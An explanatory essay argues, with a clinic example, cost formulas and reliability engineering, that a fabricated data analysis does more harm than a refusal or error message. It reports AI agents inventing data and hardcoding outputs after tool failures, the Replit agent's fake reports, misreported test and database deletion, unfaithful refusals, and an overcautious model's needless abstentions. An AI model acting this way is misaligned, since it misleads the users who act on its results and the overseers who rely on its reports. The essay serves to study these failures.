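# Why a plausible fabricated analysis does more harm than a refusal or an error message

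## What the claim compares: a fabricated analysis, a refusal and an error message

AI data-analysis tools let people ask questions about a data file in ordinary language. A language model writes and runs a short program to analyze the file, then turns the output into charts and written conclusions. When the tool cannot obtain or read the data, it can report the failure, decline the task, or return what looks like a finished analysis but isn't based on real data. People who test such tools have argued that the last of these is the worst. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) write in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* that others can later recover from a loud, honest failure but not from a silent fabrication.

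Take an invented case. A clinic manager wants fewer missed appointments. For six months her clinic has sent each patient one of two text reminders: message A gives the date and time, and message B adds what a missed appointment costs the clinic. She uploads the attendance file, in which each row holds one appointment, the message sent and whether the patient came, and she asks which message works better. The file is damaged and the tool cannot open it. She might get back any of the following:

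- an error message, which reports that the file would not open, that it appears to be damaged, and that no analysis took place;
- a refusal, which states that the tool cannot help with this file;
- a bar chart in which patients missed 18% of appointments after message A and 11% after message B, with a confident recommendation to send message B to everyone.

The figures 18 and 11 are made up, but the manager cannot tell this from the chart, which looks just as it would if the file had opened.

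### Defining the outcomes

An *error message* is a report by the system that a step failed, ideally with the cause. If the manager learns that the file is damaged, for example, she can export a fresh copy. The message also has to make clear that the step failed. Kuznetsov, Pantiukhin and colleagues (2026), in *From FAIR to AWARE*, catalogued 28 incidents from four data-analysis systems that their own group had built for the earth sciences. In one incident, a software change broke the component that searched the scientific literature, and every affected session reported that it had found no relevant documents instead of reporting that the search had failed. The equivalent at the clinic would be a tool that fails to open the file and reports zero missed appointments.

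A *refusal* is a tool's statement that it will not or cannot do a task. The reason it gives may be true or false. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that looks up an account balance and gets back unreadable characters. If the model replies that the account service returned an unreadable value, they label the reply an honest report. If it replies that it is not able to access account balances, they label it an unfaithful refusal, because the model does have that access and the lookup failed for another reason. They count both unfaithful refusals and fabrication as dishonest. This report still groups the unfaithful refusal with error messages, because it does not give the customer a false balance, though she may waste an hour on the wrong remedy.

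*Honest failure* covers both outcomes: the tool reports, one way or another, that it has no valid result.

A *fabricated analysis* is a result that the tool presents as drawn from the user's data even though it made up the data or never obtained them. It is one kind of *silent failure*, which is any failure that happens without a usable sign of it reaching a person.

### How a tool comes to analyse a file it never opened

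An assistant that cannot open a file can still produce a chart of its supposed contents because of the loop in which it works. *Interactive Evaluation of Language Models for Data Analysis* (Dutta, Gupta et al., 2025) describes one widely used design, in which the model repeatedly generates code, executes it and revises it based on the output. When the file does not open, the error text goes back to the model and not necessarily to the manager. The model may then try the file again, or it may write a few lines of code that fill a table with made-up appointments so that the rest of the program can run. Charting code works on any table with the right columns, even if the rows did not come from the file, and the model writes its conclusions from the chart.

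Qiu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *PRBench*, saw a similar sequence when they asked coding agents (language models that carry out many such steps unattended) to reproduce the numerical results of published physics papers. An agent would write plausible simulation code that crashed, ran too slowly or failed to converge on an answer. Instead of diagnosing the cause, it would then fill the required output files with hardcoded values, simplified approximations or hand-fitted curves. In one task, the plotting scripts bypassed the simulation and drew exponential curves with decay constants typed into the code. The task instructions had explicitly prohibited hardcoded outputs. Kuznetsov and colleagues found a cruder version in their own systems. After a download failed, agents filled variables named like climate-model output with random numbers.

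### The Replit incident

A case outside the laboratory occurred in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an app with an AI agent from Replit, whose service produces software from plain-language descriptions. About a week in, he complained in posts that the agent "kept covering up bugs and issues by creating fake data, fake reports", and had misreported the result of a unit test, an automatic check that a piece of code works. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) collected these posts and a later video in which he described a 4,000-record database full of fictional people.

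The incident became famous because the agent deleted a live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025). The agent then said that Lemkin could not restore the database, but he did. He told Fortune that, with what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's account.

The case is decent evidence that a commercial tool has given a customer invented data and reports, though it rests on Lemkin's own testimony about the invented data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded on 20 July, but according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*, he mainly addressed the deleted database. Lemkin had put some 100 hours into the project and caught the fakes himself, so the case doesn't show how often a less attentive customer would have noticed them.

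### Hard cases for the definition

The definition of a fabricated analysis covers how the tool presents the result and where the data behind it came from, but not whether the result is correct. One way to apply the definition is to ask whether the chart would have come out differently if the attendance file had held the opposite pattern, with message A doing better. If not, the chart has no link to the file.

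**An honest calculation mistake.** Suppose that the file opens but the tool gets the arithmetic wrong. Patients missed 90 of 900 appointments at the clinic's large site and 30 of 100 at its small one. The tool averages the two rates, 10% and 30%, and reports that patients missed 20% of appointments. The correct figure is 12%, or 120 of 1,000. *DAComp* (2025), a benchmark for data-analysis agents, records the same mistake by an agent that took a simple average of unit prices when the task called for an average weighted by revenue.

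The 20% is badly wrong, but the tool did not fabricate it. Different attendance would have produced a different figure, and anyone with the file and the code can find and fix the fault. Such faults can still be hard to notice. Kuznetsov and colleagues describe another team's test in which an agent dropped a weighting step from an analysis of river basins and, with no error appearing, produced a polished figure within a few per cent of the reference values. A mistake of this kind can do as much damage as a fabrication, but it is a different failure because the correct answer can still be recovered.

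**Incomplete data presented as complete.** In another *DAComp* case, an agent left out two required data sources and analysed 9,073 records instead of 11,838. Kaynar and colleagues describe an agent that received only half the rows of a sales table and reported "total revenue across all rows" as 32,000 dollars, when the true total was 48,750. They grade this answer as fabricated because they use the word for any wrong or unsupported value that an agent states as fact. Their fabrication rates therefore include cases like this one, which the narrower definition treats as a different kind of silent failure because the rows were real but the agent falsely claimed to have all of them.

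An analysis can be partly genuine and partly fabricated. If the damage to the clinic's file had erased every row for message B, the figure for message A could still be genuine, but any figure for message B would have to be invented.

**Sample data disclosed only in a code comment.** *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a study of AI agents on research tasks, describes a similar case. An agent was pooling the results of earlier studies, but its software could not read the numbers it needed from one source because the tables were stored as images. The agent made up group averages from assumed baselines and scraps of text, and noted in its script's comments that it was reconstructing them. It then reported pooled effects with confidence intervals and p-values, as if all the inputs had been measured. The study treats the case as borderline because some of the inputs were genuine and the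 agent did label the step a reconstruction.

Disclosure counts only if it reaches the person who will rely on the result. The same comment in the script behind the clinic's chart would warn a programmer who reviews the code before using the result. But the clinic manager never opens the code, so she would get no warning, and for her the analysis is a fabricated one.

**Labelled synthetic data** is invented data clearly marked as invented, for a demonstration or a test. The tool might report that it could not open the file, then show what the analysis would look like on made-up appointments, with "invented data" printed across the chart. It has then reported its failure honestly, and the demonstration may help the manager decide whether repairing the file is worth the trouble. A vague warning does not count as a label. Sethi and colleagues use a separate category, "hedged", for replies that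 state a value and warn that it may be unreliable. A manager who reads that the results "may contain errors" will suppose that the tool analysed her file imperfectly, when it did not analyse the file at all.

**An invented figure can happen to be right.** One of the systems that Kuznetsov and colleagues audited put an inland city about 392 kilometres from the nearest coastline. The data supplied to it contained no such distance. The figure came from the language model's general knowledge and was roughly right. Likewise, message B may really be the better reminder, and the manager who follows the fabricated chart may benefit. But the chart gives her no new reason to prefer message B, because it would have favoured message B just as strongly if the file had shown that message B drove patients away.

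Real numbers can also lack a link to what they are reported to measure. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) distinguishes fabrication, where nobody ever produced the reported number, from misattribution, where an agent produced the number but reports it for the wrong experiment, metric or run. If the clinic's tool had charted another clinic's file under this clinic's name, the chart would show real patients' data, but the manager would learn nothing about her own patients. The distinction matters for correcting the error because only a misattributed number has a true source that someone can trace.

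### The argument in premises

With the terms fixed, the claim can take the form of an argument:

1. An honest failure prompts someone to correct the problem, or at least to look for an answer elsewhere.
2. People tend to trust results that look finished.
3. Users, and non-experts above all, seldom catch a false result before they act on it.
4. False results spread to other people and documents, and they go on influencing people after a correction.
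5. The loss that comes of this trust, oversight and spread exceeds the cost of having no result.

Therefore, when a tool has no valid data, a fabricated analysis does more harm in expectation than a refusal or an error message.

These are empirical premises, and the evidence for them is uneven. In their remark about loud and silent failures, Kaynar and colleagues state the first premise and hint at the others, but they offer the remark as a reason for doing their study. Their experiments count how often agents fail in each way and do not measure the harm that results. Kuznetsov and colleagues acted on something like the conclusion. After finding invented climate records attributed to real datasets, they banned synthetic substitutes from their system, and a tool that cannot reach its real source must now return an explicit failure that identifies what is missing. This is an engineering judgement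 by people with relevant experience, not a measurement, and they warn against inferring rates from their incidents.

The fifth premise is especially open to doubt. Someone could accept the first four and still reject the conclusion by arguing that most decisions based on such results matter little, or that going without a result does more harm than it seems. If messages A and B work equally well, the fabricated chart does the clinic almost no harm and saves the manager an afternoon of work on a damaged file.

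Some fabricated analyses will turn out to be harmless or even lucky, and some error messages will come at a terrible moment. One such case does not refute the claim, because the claim concerns expected harm, which is the sum of the harms of each possible consequence, weighted by their probabilities. The claim also applies only to tools that have no valid data to work with, so it does not excuse a tool that refuses to analyse a file it could have read.

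## Comparing the expected costs

A short formula makes the comparison of expected harms explicit. Suppose that the clinic's tool has failed to open the attendance file. Four quantities then matter, with all amounts in dollars:

- E is the cost that follows an honest failure. The manager exports a fresh copy of the file, runs the analysis again and loses a day, or she decides without the analysis.
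- v is the cost of whatever checking she does when she gets a finished-looking result. She might ask a colleague to count one week's missed appointments by hand.
- q is the detection probability, the chance that she catches a fabricated result before she acts on it.
- L is the loss from acting on the fabricated result.

After an honest failure she pays E. After a fabricated analysis she first pays v for the check. With probability q she catches the fabrication, and she then has to repair the file just as she would have done after an error message, so she pays E as well. With probability 1 − q she misses it and bears L. The expected cost of a fabricated analysis, F, is therefore

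F = v + qE + (1 − q)L

and the extra cost compared with an honest failure is

F − E = v + (1 − q)(L − E).

Suppose that choosing the worse text message costs the clinic 40,000 over the next year and choosing the better one costs nothing. A chart that isn't based on the file will show the better message ahead about half the time, so acting on it loses an average of 20,000, which is L. Let E be 500 and v be 200.

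| Detection probability q | Expected cost F | Extra cost F − E |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20,200 | 19,700 |
| 0.5 | 10,450 | 9,950 |
| 0.9 | 2,650 | 2,150 |
| 0.99 | 895 | 395 |
| 1 | 700 | 200 |

A manager who catches nine out of ten fabrications pays more than five times what an error message would have cost her. Even if she catches every one, she spends 200 to learn what an error message would have shown her for free. If the argument's third premise is right and users seldom catch false results, the upper rows of the table are the realistic ones.

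The formula understates the harm of the fabricated analysis because it counts a loss of only E once a manager catches the fabrication. She may not catch it until a week later, after a deadline has passed, and even then she doesn't know that a damaged file was the cause.

### What goes into E and L

The result depends heavily on what the manager can do after an honest failure. In the example, she can repair the file for 500 and get the right answer. If the file were instead lost for good and she had to toss a coin between the two messages, she would choose the worse one half the time, so E would also be 20,000. L − E would then be zero, and the fabricated chart would cost her only the 200 she spent checking it. The gaps in the table are large because the chart keeps her from a better answer she could have gotten.

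L also varies widely between uses. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, propose a similar cost model, in which an organisation sets one dollar price for each error its language model makes and another for each time the model gives no answer. They suggest that an error might cost about $1 in an online shop's search engine and more than $100 in a hospital's medical notes.

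Their worked example, on medical diagnosis, shows how hard it is to estimate the cost of an error. They multiply an average malpractice payout of $500,000 by the chance that a diagnostic error leads to a lawsuit, about 1 in 1,500 by their figures. They give the result as about $1,000, but it should be $333. More importantly, either figure counts only the cost of the lawsuit and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue. The same problem arises at the clinic. If the worse reminder leads some patients to miss treatment, they bear most of the loss, so a manager who estimates L from the clinic's accounts will set it too low.

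### The cost of checking true results

So far v has been the cost of checking one fabricated report. But the manager doesn't know in advance which reports are fabricated, so she has to check the genuine ones too.

Suppose the tool produces 1,000 reports and 20 of them, or 2%, are fabricated but look like the rest. Checking all 1,000 at 200 each costs 200,000 and exposes at most 20 fabrications, so each one found costs at least 10,000. If she catches nine in ten, she pays 500 to redo each of the 18 she finds and loses 20,000 on each of the two she misses, for a total of 249,000. If the tool had reported all 20 failures, she would have paid only 10,000 to redo them. Of the 239,000 difference, 196,000 is the cost of checking the 980 reports that the tool did not fabricate.

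This overstates the case somewhat, because she has other reasons to check a report. For example, the same check could catch a mistake in how the tool averaged two rates. Only the checking she does because the tool might have fabricated something should count as harm from fabrication.

It isn't always worth her while to check, either. A check costs v, and it saves L − E if the report is fabricated and she catches it. If p is the share of fabricated reports, checking pays only when

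pq(L − E) > v

which in this example means when p is above about 1.1%. If only 1% of reports were fabricated, checking everything would cost her 224,500 in all and checking nothing would cost 200,000. A sensible manager would stop checking. This has an awkward consequence for tools that improve. As fabrications become rarer the total loss falls, but users lose their reason to look for them, q drops to zero, and each fabrication that remains does its full 20,000 of damage.

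Courts already face a version of this burden. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) describes how filings with invented or misused legal citations add work for an overburdened court system, since someone has to check the citations before a judge can hold a hearing. The State Bar of California has proposed a rule that would require lawyers to verify that every authority they cite exists and is accurate. Lawyers whose citations are all genuine would have to do this checking too.

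### When the fabricated analysis costs less

The order reverses, so that the fabricated analysis is the cheaper outcome, when F is smaller than E. Rearranging the formula gives the condition

(1 − q)(E − L) > v.

Neither v nor 1 − q can be negative, so this can hold only if L is smaller than E, meaning that acting on the false result does less damage than the honest failure would.

Suppose the two messages work almost equally well, so acting on the invented chart loses only 100 on average, while repairing the file still costs 500. A manager who doesn't check at all is 400 better off with the fabrication than with an error message. If she spends 200 on checking, the fabrication is cheaper only if she misses it more than half the time. Checking makes her worse off here, because each time she catches a fabrication, she spends 500 on the repair to avoid an average loss of 100.

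This reversal requires more than the comparison suggests. A manager who gets an error message could also choose between the text reminders by coin toss, with the same average loss of 100. If she knew how little was at stake, she would do that instead of repairing the file, and the error message would lead to a loss of 100 too. The fabricated chart does less harm only if some further condition holds. For example, she may not know that the stakes are low, or the clinic may not let her change anything without an analysis on file. The chart may also do better than a coin toss because of what the model learned about text reminders in training.

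### A plausible invention as an informed guess

That last possibility is a serious objection to the whole comparison. A language model has been trained on a great deal of text about clinics, reminders and missed appointments, so a figure it invents may be a reasonable guess, and may be better than the manager's own. The example above ruled this out by treating the chart as a coin toss.

A little statistics makes the objection precise. Suppose that the manager wants to know what percentage of appointments patients miss after message B. She has an estimate of her own, and its typical error is 10 percentage points. Statisticians usually work with the square of the typical error, the error variance, so let her estimate have error variance T = 100. Let the invented figure have error variance S, and assume that its errors are independent of hers and that neither source leans systematically high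 or low. She combines the two by giving the invented figure weight w and her own estimate weight 1 − w. The mean squared error of the combination is

(1 − w)²T + w²S.

She is worse off than with her own estimate alone if this exceeds T, and some algebra turns that into the condition

S > T(2 − w)/w.

A person who puts 80% of the weight on the chart (w = 0.8) is therefore worse off if S is above 150. If S is 225, which corresponds to a typical error of 15 points, her mean squared error rises from 100 to 148. If S is 100, so that the fabricated figure is as accurate as her own estimate, her mean squared error falls to 68. The objection holds in the second case, because using the fabricated figure has improved her estimate.

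But in both cases she is badly overconfident. A weight of 0.8 would be right for a figure with an error variance of 25, or a typical error of 5 points, which is roughly what someone might expect of a figure computed from real attendance data. After combining the two, she believes her error variance is 20, when it is really 148 in the bad case and 68 in the good one. If the errors are normally distributed, her 95% range for the true percentage will contain it about 53% of the time in the bad case and about 71% of the time in the good one. Because she is so sure of her estimate, she has little reason to repair the file, and she may commit more money to the new message than she would if she were relying on a guess.

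*OpenEstimate* (Renda, Ross and colleagues, 2025) tested how well language models guess by asking six of them to estimate 178 statistics that were unlikely to appear in their training data, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. It compared each guess with what a statistician would estimate from a handful of randomly drawn records. Most of the models had average errors no better than those of an estimate from five records, and some did significantly worse. OpenAI's o4-mini beat the five-record estimate 74% of the time on health statistics but only 37% of the time on salaries. Against an estimate from 30 records, those figures fell to 38% and 9%.

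Five of the clinic's appointments would tell the manager very little. If patients miss about 15% of appointments, an estimate from five of them has a typical error of about 16 points, slightly worse than the bad case above. Even five records have some value, and the guesses did help when the researchers combined them properly with real data. Applying the test's result to the clinic in this way is imprecise, and newer models than those tested may guess better, perhaps especially on a subject with a large literature. The manager may also guess better about her own clinic than a typical error of 10 points implies.

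Two further facts weaken the objection. First, Renda and colleagues asked the models for their best estimates, whereas a tool that fabricates an analysis often only has to produce numbers that let the rest of its program run. The agents that filled in climate variables, for example, used random numbers rather than informed guesses. Second, assuming independent errors favours the objection. If the model and the manager both rely on the same conventional wisdom about reminders, their errors will tend to be in the same direction. With a correlation of 0.5, her mean squared error in the good case falls only to 84, instead of 68.

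Most importantly, the manager can benefit from the guess without a fabrication. Suppose the tool reports that it couldn't open the file, then offers a figure labelled as a guess with a typical error of 15 points. She can then give it the right weight, about 0.31, and her mean squared error falls to 69. The guess now improves her estimate, although it made it worse when she took it for data. If the guess is as good as her own, the right weight is 0.5 and her error falls to 50, compared with 68 when she misread its source. So even where the objection holds, it supports a labelled guess more than a fabricated analysis.

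### Why an ideal decision-maker would come to no harm

An extra piece of information can leave someone worse off, but not an ideal decision-maker. The standard result goes back to the statistician David Blackwell. In decision theory, an *experiment* is any procedure whose outcome depends partly on chance and partly on the facts in question, such as drawing a sample of appointments. *Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) uses an existing definition, under which one experiment is more informative than another if, in every decision problem, a person using it can do at least as well as a person using the other. By this definition, any experiment is at least as informative as none, because a person can always ignore the outcome.

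The fabricated chart would therefore not harm an ideal decision-maker. She would know that the tool would have drawn the same chart whichever message worked better, so she would ignore it. But *Value of Partial Information* (Eichberger and Pasichnichenko, 2025) points out that Blackwell's analysis applies to people who know how the information they receive comes about. The clinic manager doesn't know how the chart was made. She believes it is a count of several thousand appointments, and given that belief, it is reasonable for her to rely on it. Her mistake is about the chart's source, and the tool caused it by presenting the chart as an analysis of her file.

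One objection is that experienced users know, at least roughly, that these tools sometimes make things up. Suppose a manager knows that exactly 2% of her reports are fabricated, but not which ones, and reasons flawlessly from there. Would she still be better off with a tool that refused or returned an error instead of fabricating?

She would be at least as well off with an honest tool, which sends an error message in those 2% of cases, and Blackwell's framework explains why. Whenever she got an error message, she could discard it and draw up a random chart herself. If she then mixed that chart in with the real ones and forgot which was which, she would have exactly what the fabricating tool would have given her. So she could achieve anything with the honest tool that she could with the fabricating one, and she can usually do better by keeping the error message. This holds for every decision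 and for any values of E and L, as long as she responds to the error message in the best way available to her.

The argument fails if the model's fabrications contain knowledge she lacks, since she couldn't reproduce them with random charts. But a tool that reported the failure and added a labelled guess would again leave her better off, because she could recreate the fabrication by removing the label. The argument also depends on her reasoning flawlessly. Real people may panic at an error message or give up on a question they could have answered another way, which may make E larger for them than it needs to be.

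### How sure a tool should be before it answers

The same costs can determine when a tool should answer. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied this problem for machines that read printed characters. A worn or smudged character might be a 3 or an 8, and the machine could name one or reject the character. Chow assigned a cost to each outcome and derived the rule with the lowest expected cost. He returned to it in 1970, and it is now called Chow's rule.

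In the simplest form, a correct answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs 1 and a rejection costs c. If the most likely answer has probability p of being right, the expected cost of giving it is 1 − p, so the machine should answer only if 1 − p is less than c. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), c is 0.2, so the machine should answer only when p is above 0.8. Highleyman (1962) worked with the case in which an error costs more than a rejection, which corresponds to L being larger than E.

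At the clinic, a wrong recommendation costs 40,000 and an honest failure costs 500, so c is 500 divided by 40,000, or 0.0125. If the manager always acts on the tool's recommendations, the tool should recommend a message only when it is more than 98.75% sure that message is better. For the fabricated chart, the corresponding figure was 50%.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) reports that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probability estimates it relies on contain errors. This is a problem with language models, since Renda and colleagues found only a weak relationship between how confident the models were in their estimates and how accurate those estimates were.

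*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes applying the same logic to the tests developers use to compare language models. It argues that models keep producing confident falsehoods partly because most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that scheme, guessing can raise a model's score but never lower it. Of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit.

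They propose that each question state a *confidence target*, t. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model with probability p of being right then expects to score

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero only if p is greater than t. So answering pays only for a model whose confidence exceeds the target. At a target of 0.5 a wrong answer loses 1 point, and at 0.9 it loses 9. For a target of 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2, but the formula gives 3.

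This is Chow's rule with t in place of 1 − c. The clinic's costs correspond to a target of 0.9875 and a penalty of 79 points for a wrong answer. Ordinary benchmarks set the penalty at zero, so they treat a false result and an honest failure as equally bad. Kalai and colleagues concede that the penalty should ideally reflect the likely real-world harm, but they consider this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. Their scheme also penalizes small and large errors equally.

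Nobody seems to have measured the ratio between the two costs for a real task. Demir scores legal models by treating each wrong citation as equal to k needless reviews, but knows of no empirical estimate of k for legal research and uses values of 1, 5 and 10 as illustrations.

The experiment gives an idea of how much the choice of k matters. Demir gave ten models 5,314 passages from American court opinions. Each passage cited a case, and the models had to choose from a list the holding (the legal point the case decided) that the court had cited it for. For 1,670 of the passages, the right holding was missing from the list, and the correct response was "none of these". The six ordinary language models picked a wrong holding for 38% to 86% of those passages. The most cautious model, Jev, which returns a probability for each option instead of text, did so for 30%. But Jev also abstained on 26%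 of the passages for which the right holding was on the list, while every ordinary language model abstained on fewer than 8%.

Compared with the best of the ordinary models, Jev therefore avoided about 130 wrong picks where the right holding was missing, but added at least 660 needless abstentions. On those counts alone, its caution is worthwhile only if a wrong citation does at least five times as much harm as a needless lookup. If the right holding were missing from only one list in ten, the same error rates would raise that threshold to more than 20 times. The true thresholds may be lower, because the counts leave out wrong picks where the right holding was on the list, and a cautious model probably makes fewer of those too.

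Jev has this drawback because it must judge from the passage alone whether the right holding is missing. A data-analysis tool that fails to open a file has a much easier task, because the failed step has already produced an error message. The tool can report that failure without rejecting any file it could have read.

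## Why an error stops the work and a plausible result does not

When a step in a program fails, an error message stops the work. A good one also gives the time, place and cause of the failure. Jim Shore's *Fail Fast* (2004), an article for programmers, illustrates the benefit with a program that looks up a setting in a file but can't find it because of a typo. If the program carries on with a default value, everything seems fine until customers run into mysterious slowdowns, and finding the cause may take days. If it stops at once with a message that names the missing setting and the file, the developer fixes the typo in 30 seconds.

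In what programmers call *fail-fast* design, software stops immediately and visibly when something goes wrong instead of working around the problem. Shore promises that most bugs will be much easier to find, though not that there will be fewer of them, at least at first. The Cooperative Computing Lab's *Fail Fast, Fail Often* gives similar advice for software built in layers, where one program calls on another. The lab argues that each layer should define the conditions under which it fails and then fail as often as it needs to, even where quiet retries might seem helpful, as in a function that spends an hour trying to copy a file. Both texts rest on reasoning and experience, and Shore's figures of days and seconds are illustrative, not measured.

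The same four things would help the clinic manager. With no chart, she has nothing to act on by mistake. If the file opened normally on Friday and the error appears on Monday morning, the file was damaged over the weekend. The message identifies the file as the problem, so she doesn't waste time reinstalling the tool. It also gives the cause, so she knows to export a fresh copy. A fabricated chart gives her none of this. If she starts to doubt it three months later, she will have to work out for herself when, where and why things went wrong.

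### Three steps later at the clinic

Suppose a result from the tool normally passes through three more steps. A reporting program copies it into the clinic's monthly report, the manager reads the report and chooses a message, and a receptionist changes the reminder system's settings.

If the tool returns an error, the reporting program has no chart to copy, and the manager finds the error message where the chart should be. At the second step she has no evidence for choosing a message, but she knows why, so she exports the file again and reruns the analysis. The receptionist then changes the settings a day late, to the message that the attendance data support. Meanwhile, patients keep receiving both messages, which does the clinic little harm and adds a day of data.

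If the tool returns a fabricated chart, the reporting program copies it because it has the expected format. The manager sees 18% against 11% and picks message B, and the receptionist switches every patient to it. The work continues without anyone being obviously careless, because each step had the chart or instruction it required.

The third step also makes the mistake harder to discover. Once every patient gets message B, the clinic no longer collects the data that could have shown message A was better. If missed appointments rise the next month, the manager can blame the weather or the school holidays, and it would be hard to show from the new attendance data that she is wrong. She can still find the mistake using the old records if she thinks to check them.

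### Gray failure

Large computer systems have a similar problem with machines that only partly work. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes incidents at Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. A cloud service keeps spare machines and switches to them when it detects that one has failed. Many services detect failures using a heartbeat, a signal that a machine sends at regular intervals while it is running. In one type of incident, a fault such as a driver bug left a customer's virtual machine with severe network problems. Its heartbeat travelled by an internal route that still worked, so the monitor kept recording the machine as healthy, and no repair began until a user complained.

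"Gray Failure: The Achilles' Heel of Cloud-Scale Systems" defines a *gray failure* as a problem that at least one application using a system detects but the system's own monitor does not. Such a failure can do more damage than a complete breakdown. Azure's data centres connect their servers through several core switches. If one switch crashes, the network sends traffic through the others and applications usually carry on unaffected. If a switch randomly drops some packets, the network typically keeps sending traffic through it.

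The effect can be large because a single request often involves many servers. If a request goes out to m servers through n core switches, the probability that it passes through one particular switch at least once is

1 − ((n − 1)/n)^m

With four switches and ten servers, this comes to about 94%, so one faulty switch would delay nearly every request. Adding spare switches can make the problem worse because it raises the chance that at least one switch is dropping packets.

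Huang and colleagues say from experience that gray failure causes most cloud incidents, though they give no count. Li and Huang (2024), in a talk also called *Gray Failure*, still blamed the major breakdowns on such subtle faults. Gray failure may account for so many incidents partly because engineers have automated the response to crashes so well. If a service replaces a crashed machine within seconds, the crash never becomes an incident. That would support the argument's first premise, that a visible failure prompts a correction.

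A fabricated analysis is harder to notice than a gray failure. In a gray failure, the people affected can complain, and the fault often grows until the system goes down and the monitor detects it too. The clinic manager sees nothing to complain about because the chart looks good, and the tool's program finished without crashing. Huang and colleagues classify cases by whether the user and the monitor each see a problem. When neither does, they count no failure, and an uncaught fabricated analysis would fall into that category.

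### How many copies it takes to survive a wrong answer

The usual protection against machine failure is to run several copies of the same program on separate machines. Computer scientists have worked out how many more copies are needed when machines can give wrong answers than when they can only stop.

The mildest case is a *fail-stop* machine. Schneider's *Byzantine Generals in Action* defines it as one that halts instead of making an error that other machines might see, and whose halting the other machines can detect. A *Byzantine* failure is the other extreme. The machine may do anything, including giving different answers to different machines or colluding with other faulty ones.

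Schneider's *Implementing Fault-Tolerant Services Using the State Machine Approach* (1990) gives the number of copies a system needs to survive f faulty machines. If faulty machines only stop and never return wrong answers, the system needs f + 1 copies, because the one left after f have stopped still gives a correct answer. If they can return wrong answers, the system needs 2f + 1 copies, so that the f + 1 correct ones can outvote the f wrong ones.

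Both numbers depend on the assumption that failures are independent, so that one fault affects only one copy. They also depend on the assumption that the copies start in the same state, process the same requests in the same order, and always produce the same output from the same requests.

Getting every copy to agree on those requests is difficult if some machines are Byzantine. Suppose machine A sends machines B and C the number of appointments in the file. B receives "1,000" from A, but C forwards "1,200" as the number it received from A. Either A sent two different numbers or C changed the one it received, and B can't determine which. A fourth machine solves the problem, because B can then take the majority of three reports. Krishnamurthy's lecture *Byzantine Fault Tolerance* states that, in general, a system needs 3f + 1 copies to handle f such faults. That number applies when messages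 are unsigned. If A had to sign its messages, C could not forge one from A, and if messages also arrived within a known time, fewer machines could reach agreement.

| Faulty machines to survive (f) | They only stop: f + 1 | They return wrong values and the copies vote: 2f + 1 | They behave arbitrarily and the copies must agree without signatures: 3f + 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
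| 3 | 4 | 7 | 10 |

The low figure for machines that stop applies only if the other machines can detect the stop. On a real network, a crashed machine can look the same as one whose messages are slow to arrive. Paxos and Raft, two widely used methods for keeping copies consistent, therefore need 2f + 1 copies even when machines fail only by stopping, according to University of Utah lecture slides. This means that guarding against an undetected halt takes about as many copies as guarding against a wrong value.

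These numbers don't apply directly to AI tools. Suppose the clinic manager gives the damaged file to three tools and follows the majority. The independence assumption fails because all three tools read the same damaged file. If all three return error messages, she repairs the file. If all three fabricate charts, at least two must agree because there are only two messages to recommend, so the vote always produces a winner. If the recommendations are random, all three will agree a quarter of the time.

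She would do better to compare the percentages. Three invented charts are unlikely to show the same figures, and if they disagreed, she would know that something is wrong, though not what. Comparing copies can reveal a failure she would otherwise miss, but she has to do the extra runs and the comparison every time, even when the file is fine.

### What agents do with a denial and with partial data

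The argument so far rests on reasoning and engineering experience, but Kaynar and colleagues tested part of it experimentally. When an AI agent calls a tool, the agent is the next step in the workflow, so their results show whether a failed step stops the steps after it.

The researchers wrote 30 tasks that required an agent to use tools such as a file reader, a database and a calculator, then made one tool call fail in one of nine ways. Some faults were temporary, so a second try worked half the time, and others lasted for the whole run. Agents could still reach the right answer to every task by working around the fault. Four agents completed 525 runs each, or 2,100 in all, and a separate language model compared each final answer with the known correct one.

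Overall, 45.6% of the runs ended with the right answer, 37.1% in honest failure and 17.3% in what the study calls fabrication. The results varied a great deal with the kind of fault:

| Fault | Correct (%) | Fabricated (%) | Honest failure (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Malformed data | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
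| Database locked | 55.3 | 6.1 | 38.6 |

The agents found a permission denial much harder to work around than partial data, but they were more honest about it. Among the runs that did not reach the right answer, 63% of those with partial data ended in fabrication, compared with 16% of those with a permission denial. The figure for partial data is probably too low, because the fault changed nothing in 84 of the 307 runs where it occurred, for example when the tool had only one row to return.

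Some faults are harder to work around than others, so the researchers kept the tasks, the tool and the moment of failure the same and changed only what the failed call returned. Runs ended in fabrication 35.2% of the time when the call returned misleading partial data, about 20% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned an explicit denial. The denial also led to more right answers than the partial data, 60.5% against 42.0%. An agent that learns it can't have the data often looks for them elsewhere, but it has no obvious reason to look if it already has some of them. This is the best evidence here for the first premise, though it comes from agents rather than people.

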